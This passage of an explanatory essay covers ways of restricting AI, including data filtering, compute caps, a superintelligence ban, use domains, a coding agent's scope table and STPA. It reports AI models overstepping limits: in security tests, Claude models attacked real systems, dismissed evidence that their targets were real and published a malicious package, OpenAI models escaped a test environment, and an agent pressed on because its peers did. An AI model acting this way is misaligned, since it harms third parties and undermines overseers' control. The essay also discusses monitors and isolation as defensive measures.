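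This is true, but it matters less than it might seem. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, including texts about things they know nothing about. A program that picked tokens at random from a list of 50,000 would produce any particular 100-token recipe with a probability of about 10<sup>−470</sup>. People can safely ignore a probability that small, but perhaps not a probability of one in a billion if a model answers billions of questions. The risk depends on how small the probability is and how easily someone can raise it again. Dutt and colleagues say that their results don't show alignment to be impossible. The theorem also doesn't apply if separate software blocks an output completely, as with a device that can send only ten fixed messages.

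### Leaving biology out of the training data

Researchers have tested removal most thoroughly in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did much worse on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

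The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Limiting what a model knows therefore works better when its outside connections are also limited.

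Filtering also affects specialised biological models, but retraining can undo it cheaply. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on protein sequences with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations, but the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. Someone with the missing sequences could restore almost all of the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The same team estimates that retraining the filtered language model of O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50 if a suitable set of texts were available.

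The losses in performance also differed widely between viruses, which the average does not show. Most of the loss was on a single family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models had performed best. Regulators who wanted protection against a particular virus would have to test models on that virus.

Developers may be able to make retraining more expensive. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with extra training steps that pushed a model away from medical knowledge, chosen as a harmless test case. For a model with a billion parameters, catching up with an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. If protein models showed the same increase, the cost would rise from $80 to about $1,600. That might discourage a curious student, but not a well-funded group. Filtering protects much better if the developer keeps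 the weights private, because outsiders then can't retrain the model freely.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

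The cuts therefore made the new model slightly worse at hacking, but it was still far better at it than the old one. Its score rose by 48 percentage points, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the cuts. They seem to have hardly affected its ordinary programming, since it scored 65.7% on a separate test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The cuts could limit what that later training taught but couldn't remove what the base had already learned, which may help explain why their effect was so small. Another possible reason is that a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at finding and exploiting flaws in programs.

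Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's uncut version would have beaten that score, and the released one fell short of it. Moonshot achieved its aim, but the example also shows how little one developer's restraint can do when another free model is more capable.

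### Do design limits last?

The objection that people can easily turn tools into agents is largely correct. If a predictor can estimate which of 100 actions would most increase profits, a short program can carry out that action and query the predictor again. Bengio and colleagues concede that people could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, and say that preventing this will take technical safeguards, security and laws. Autonomy, memory and connections depend mostly on the software around a model, which anyone who runs the model can rewrite. Developers can enforce limits on them while the model stays on their servers. Once people download the weights, the developer can't enforce these limits, and the only remaining restraints on users are gaps in the model's knowledge and the difficulty of training it further.

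Harmful and useful abilities also overlap, so removing the harmful ones can remove useful ones too. Vaccine researchers need models that understand viruses, and a company needs to find flaws in its own software before criminals do. Developers can reduce this loss by concentrating the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer can then make two versions, a complete one for trusted users and one with that part deleted for everybody else. Someone still has to decide whom to trust, and the complete version has to stay secret.

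Compute caps have a different weakness because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of operations. As long as they do, a fixed cap will allow more capable models every year.

If efficiency doubles each year, then after five years 10<sup>27</sup> operations would achieve what took 3.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> at the start. Aguirre's plan allows an international agency to lower the cap to compensate. But after ten yearly halvings the cap would be about a thousandth of its original level, and many more organisations would own enough chips to exceed it. A compute cap might work well for some years and then become steadily harder to enforce.

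Restricted systems may also lose customers to unrestricted ones. A company might buy an agent that asks for approval 20 times a day, while a competitor's agent finishes the same work overnight. Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and countries to favour more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will find it easier to agree if safer designs can provide most of the benefits. Whether such designs can do so depends on how much of AI's value comes from autonomy. A drug researcher may lose little by using a tool that only answers questions, but a company that wants software to repair its servers at night would lose most of the benefit.

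### A ban on superintelligence

The broadest restriction on design would ban building superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to do so now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Aguirre argues that such a system would be inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it, and that it would take power from whoever built it. He adds that many dangers would remain even if it reliably did what its owners wanted. For example, a few companies could end up running most of the economy, and a country that feared a rival's system might start a war to stop it.

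Aguirre would let humanity decide later to lift the ban and build more powerful systems, once it had the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI, but expects specialised tools to provide most of AGI's benefits. He argues that if the wait proves unnecessary, people can still have the rest later.

The simplest argument against a ban on superintelligence is that some people would die before they could benefit from it. Those who want superintelligence hope that it will cure all diseases, reverse ageing and produce breakthroughs in energy. Governments may also fear that a rival will build it in secret and gain a decisive military advantage. If the most cautious countries obeyed the ban and the least cautious didn't, the ban could make the outcome worse.

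A permanent ban would also prevent research that might make superintelligence safe. Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI to help people build more intelligent systems with less risk. Someone who finds this plan promising could support a ban on superintelligent agents but oppose a ban on all superintelligence. Advocates of the broader ban can reply that a system without goals is still dangerous if its users can easily turn it into an agent.

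Any ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply. AI systems already far surpass people at some tasks, such as predicting the structures of huge numbers of proteins, but not at all tasks. A ban on superhuman ability in even one field would cover existing systems, while a ban that applied only to systems superhuman in every field would allow one that surpassed people in all fields but one. Inspectors also can't measure a model's abilities before training, so a law that defined superintelligence by ability would require developers to stop and test each large model several times during training. A law that set a compute limit would let inspectors act before training began, but the agency in charge would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved.

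## Restricting where and how a system is used

People can also restrict a system's use, whatever its design. Makers of driverless cars already do this. A car that is safe on a dry city street at noon may be dangerous on a mountain road in fog, so the maker argues that it is safe only under stated conditions, called its operational design domain.

### Driverless cars

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the maker sets the domain and the car must recognise the domain's boundaries. The car has to detect rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings and road type. If it reaches a boundary, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", signalling to the people around it and stopping in the safest possible place. It may drive on only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone.

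The car must also anticipate leaving its domain, because stopping takes time. The regulation normally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop. If the car detects fog only as it enters, it travels those 24 metres outside its domain.

The regulation counts a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a human driver in comparable situations within the domain, so it doesn't require certainty. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), makers must have their safety management systems audited, ensure that their cars drive at least as well as a competent human, and keep monitoring the cars on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*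 (2026) describes the draft as based on a safety case, with no single performance figure that every car must reach.

### Can a general-purpose model have a domain?

Restricting use to set domains works for cars because a car can sense the weather and stopping is usually safer than driving on. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, and the text often doesn't show what someone will do with the answer. For example, a request to find flaws in a program might come from the program's owner or from a criminal.

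Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that certifying a frontier model can't settle whether it is safe, because harm arises from how the model interacts with people, other technical systems and its surroundings. A model with countless uses also suffers from what engineers call the "curse of flexibility", because nobody understands what it should and should not do. Dobbe concludes that a "safe frontier model" is a contradiction in terms.

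The same model might suggest corrections to a programmer or have administrator access to a hospital's computers. No test of the model alone can show that both uses are safe, but such tests can still be useful. Regulators certify aircraft engines separately from aircraft, with operating limits that the aircraft's designer must respect. A developer could likewise publish a model's error rates on certain tasks, and a company that builds a product with the model could cite them when arguing that the product is safe.

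Dobbe also warns that companies can cheat at certification. The head of an American peanut company ordered staff to repeat tests for salmonella until the results were negative, and nine people died. This is a good reason to use independent inspectors, but a company could cheat in the same way when certifying a particular use.

Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment under open-ended conditions, but accepts that AI can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A general-purpose model can therefore have a limited domain of use if someone builds a restricted product around it. Software outside the model then has to do what the car's sensors and brakes do.

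### A scope for a coding agent

Suppose the company wants an agent to maintain the code of its online shop. It could write a scope statement like this one, with illustrative numbers:

| | Limit | Assumption | How a breach shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Edit a copy of the shop's code and run its tests, but not release changes | The tests can't start programs with wider permissions | The software that runs the tools refuses and logs any other request |
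| Data | The code and 1,000 invented customer records | Nobody has left real records or passwords in the code | A search for real names and passwords before each job |
| Network | The model's own service and one internal store of approved software | The agent can't reach any other address | A test connection to an outside address, which must fail before the job starts |
| Running time | Two hours a job | The timer runs where the agent can't change it | A second machine looks for programs still running after two hours |
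| Spending | $40 a job and $500 a day | Every paid service charges the same account | The account refuses further charges and alerts an engineer |

If the assumptions hold, the agent can't spend more than $15,000 in a 30-day month, however badly it behaves. The company therefore has to keep checking them.

After any breach, software outside the agent ends the job, cuts the machine's connections and saves the logs. No new job starts until an engineer has found and removed the cause. Stopping is harmless here because the shop keeps running its old code. Stopping would be riskier if the agent were converting the live customer database, because the shop might be unable to read a half-converted one. The company should therefore not give the agent jobs that nobody can safely interrupt, unless it can undo them.

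The outside software can't detect ambiguous instructions, so the agent also needs its own fallback. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises that an agent should ask for clarification or abstain when the stakes are high, rather than risk a confident error.

### Looking for gaps

Engineers of safety-critical systems have a method for finding what such a statement leaves out, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt it to AI. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws the control loop and asks how each control action could become unsafe. There are four ways, which the company can apply to the action "stop the job":

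| The control action | What might happen at the company |
|---|---|
| Doesn't happen when necessary | The alert goes to an engineer who left last month |
| Happens when unnecessary | False alarms stop five jobs a day, so someone switches the alarm off |
| Happens at the wrong time | Charges take six hours to appear, so an agent spending $100 an hour can spend $200 in a two-hour job with a $40 limit |
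| Lasts for the wrong time | The scheduler restarts the job after ten minutes, before anyone has looked at it |

The analyst then looks for causes in each part of the loop. The engineer may be mistaken about the system, for instance because a colleague has replaced the invented customer records with real ones. The stop command may end the agent but not a program the agent started. The logs may record refused requests but not permitted ones, so nobody can reconstruct what happened.

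Barrett and colleagues stress that a loss can occur even if every part works as intended. The scope statement has a serious gap of this kind, because the agent can't reach the real customer records but the code it writes will once the company releases it. Even if the agent obeys every limit, the code passes every test and an engineer approves it, the shop could still delete the records. The scope therefore has to cover the agent's code as well as the agent. For example, the company could run the shop under an account that can add and change records but not delete them, and keep old versions of changed records in a backup.

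Barrett and colleagues don't promise that the method finds every hazard, and they didn't compare it with other methods. They analysed one simple loop, in which people control a system that contains AI, and left out teams of agents and self-improving systems. They leave open whether the method works for superintelligence, but suggest that trying to draw the loop might help designers see that a system is uncontrollable and that they shouldn't build it.

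### When the network assumption failed

In 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The scope of their work was based on the false assumption that they had no internet access, and their instructions didn't list which systems they could attack.

The earliest of the four cases dates from January, but nobody noticed for months. Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations it had reached hadn't detected the activity either.

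That first account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In September, Anthropic revised this view after finding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a task. The models differed in how they responded to the evidence:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
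- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In reruns, clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

A better list of permitted targets might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but it is less clear that it would have stopped Mythos 5. The simplest and most dependable remedy would have been for the testers to try opening an outside web page from the test machine before each run, which would have revealed the open connection. An alarm on outgoing traffic could have caught it during the run. The coding agent's two-hour limit would also have cut every run short, since each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, though perhaps not before the harm began.

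Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The company now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, and to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt. A monitor given these limits must end the run if the model breaks them. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another way.

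Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access and then finds a working connection, it may conclude that the internet it sees is part of the simulation. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

Instructions alone aren't enough, however. In an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems, but they are far too high for a company to rely on the prompt alone.

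Checking for an open connection is also not enough if a model can break through a closed one. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so testers also need a second barrier and a monitor that can stop the run. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents, while a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

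### From one agent to a team

Permissions that are safe for one agent may not be safe for several. For example, if one agent can read customer records but has no internet access, and another has internet access but can't read the records, neither can leak them alone. But if they share a folder, the first can save the records there and the second can send them out. Similarly, 50 agents that are each limited to spending $500 a day can together spend $25,000 a day.

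Teams of agents can also behave less safely than single agents for reasons other than their permissions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

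A company can't infer from one task how safely a team of agents will handle another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

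Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on its own part of the program. The teams tested the whole program less often, detected the missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did detect it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to four points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. An AI model judged from the transcripts whether each behaviour had occurred, and the adjustment can't prove causation. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

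Narrowing an agent's scope can encourage this problem. An agent told to edit only the payment code may see a fault in the login code and, following its instructions, leave it alone. But letting every agent change anything would also be dangerous. The most reliable remedy in the experiments was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole system and give one coder the authority to fix safety problems anywhere in it. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The experiments covered only Claude models and tasks designed to set safety against business goals, so the size of the gap in ordinary work is unknown.

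Other agents can also influence whether an agent respects its scope. Großmann quotes an agent from the OpenAI incident that recognised the attack as outside its intended scope but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A company that runs a team of agents therefore needs limits on the team as a whole, such as one spending account and one record of everything they send out.

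### Laws and developers' thresholds

The EU's AI Act restricts AI largely by use. It has banned some uses since 2 February 2025, including social scoring and, with a few exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. A ban on apps that make fake nude images of people took effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing who can get a loan, remain legal but will require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, they will start on 2 August 2028.

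Maintaining an online shop's code is not on the high-risk list. If the company asked the same agent to screen job applicants, that use would be high-risk even though the model was unchanged. Rules based on use have the advantage of treating these two uses differently, but they can miss dangers that a model brings to every use. The Act therefore also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The code of practice for these models, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, covers the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

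AI developers have thresholds of their own, based on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way a model can reach it is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI commits to having safeguards for such a model while it is still developing the model. The escape in July 2026 is a reason to take the threshold seriously, though it doesn't establish that a model could do this to many systems.

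Thresholds like this are useful because a dangerous ability matters in many uses. But to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers often have to run it without its usual safeguards, as they did in the Claude incidents. This testing is also a use of the model, and its scope needs to be particularly strict.

A developer can also change its own commitments. Anthropic once committed to pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In August, it called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. By then it had temporarily paused its security tests and some of its riskier training, so it can still choose to pause, but outsiders can't count on it to do so. The company's argument for coordination has some force, because a developer that stops alone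 may fall behind. Until there is an agreement, though, the developer decides for itself whether to go on.

### Who can widen a scope

A carmaker sets its car's operating domain but needs an authority's approval to sell the car. Changing the AI Act's bans requires new legislation. At the company, anyone who can edit the agent's permissions can widen its scope, whatever the scope statement allows. The agent should never be able to edit its own permissions, and the manager who wants the work done faster shouldn't be the only person who approves a change.

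Even with such rules, scopes tend to widen. Barrett and colleagues describe how organisations relax their controls after a period without accidents, though they may only have been lucky. People may also become too dependent on a system to be willing to switch it off. At the company, an engineer might open a network connection for an urgent repair and forget to close it. If the company grants one lasting exception a week, it will have 52 after a year. Someone may have checked each exception separately, but the 52 exceptions form 1,326 pairs, and some exceptions may be dangerous only in combination.

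A good safety record is weak evidence for expanding what an agent is allowed to do, because it covers only the work the agent did under the old limits. If the company lets the agent release code directly to the shop, the agent's earlier work provides little evidence about how often a release will go wrong.

The company can slow this drift by giving every exception an expiry date, so that a connection closes unless someone justifies it again. It can also have an inspector regularly attempt each forbidden action from the agent's account. If the inspector reaches an outside address, the agent could have reached it too, and the company should stop the agent's work until it has closed the connection.
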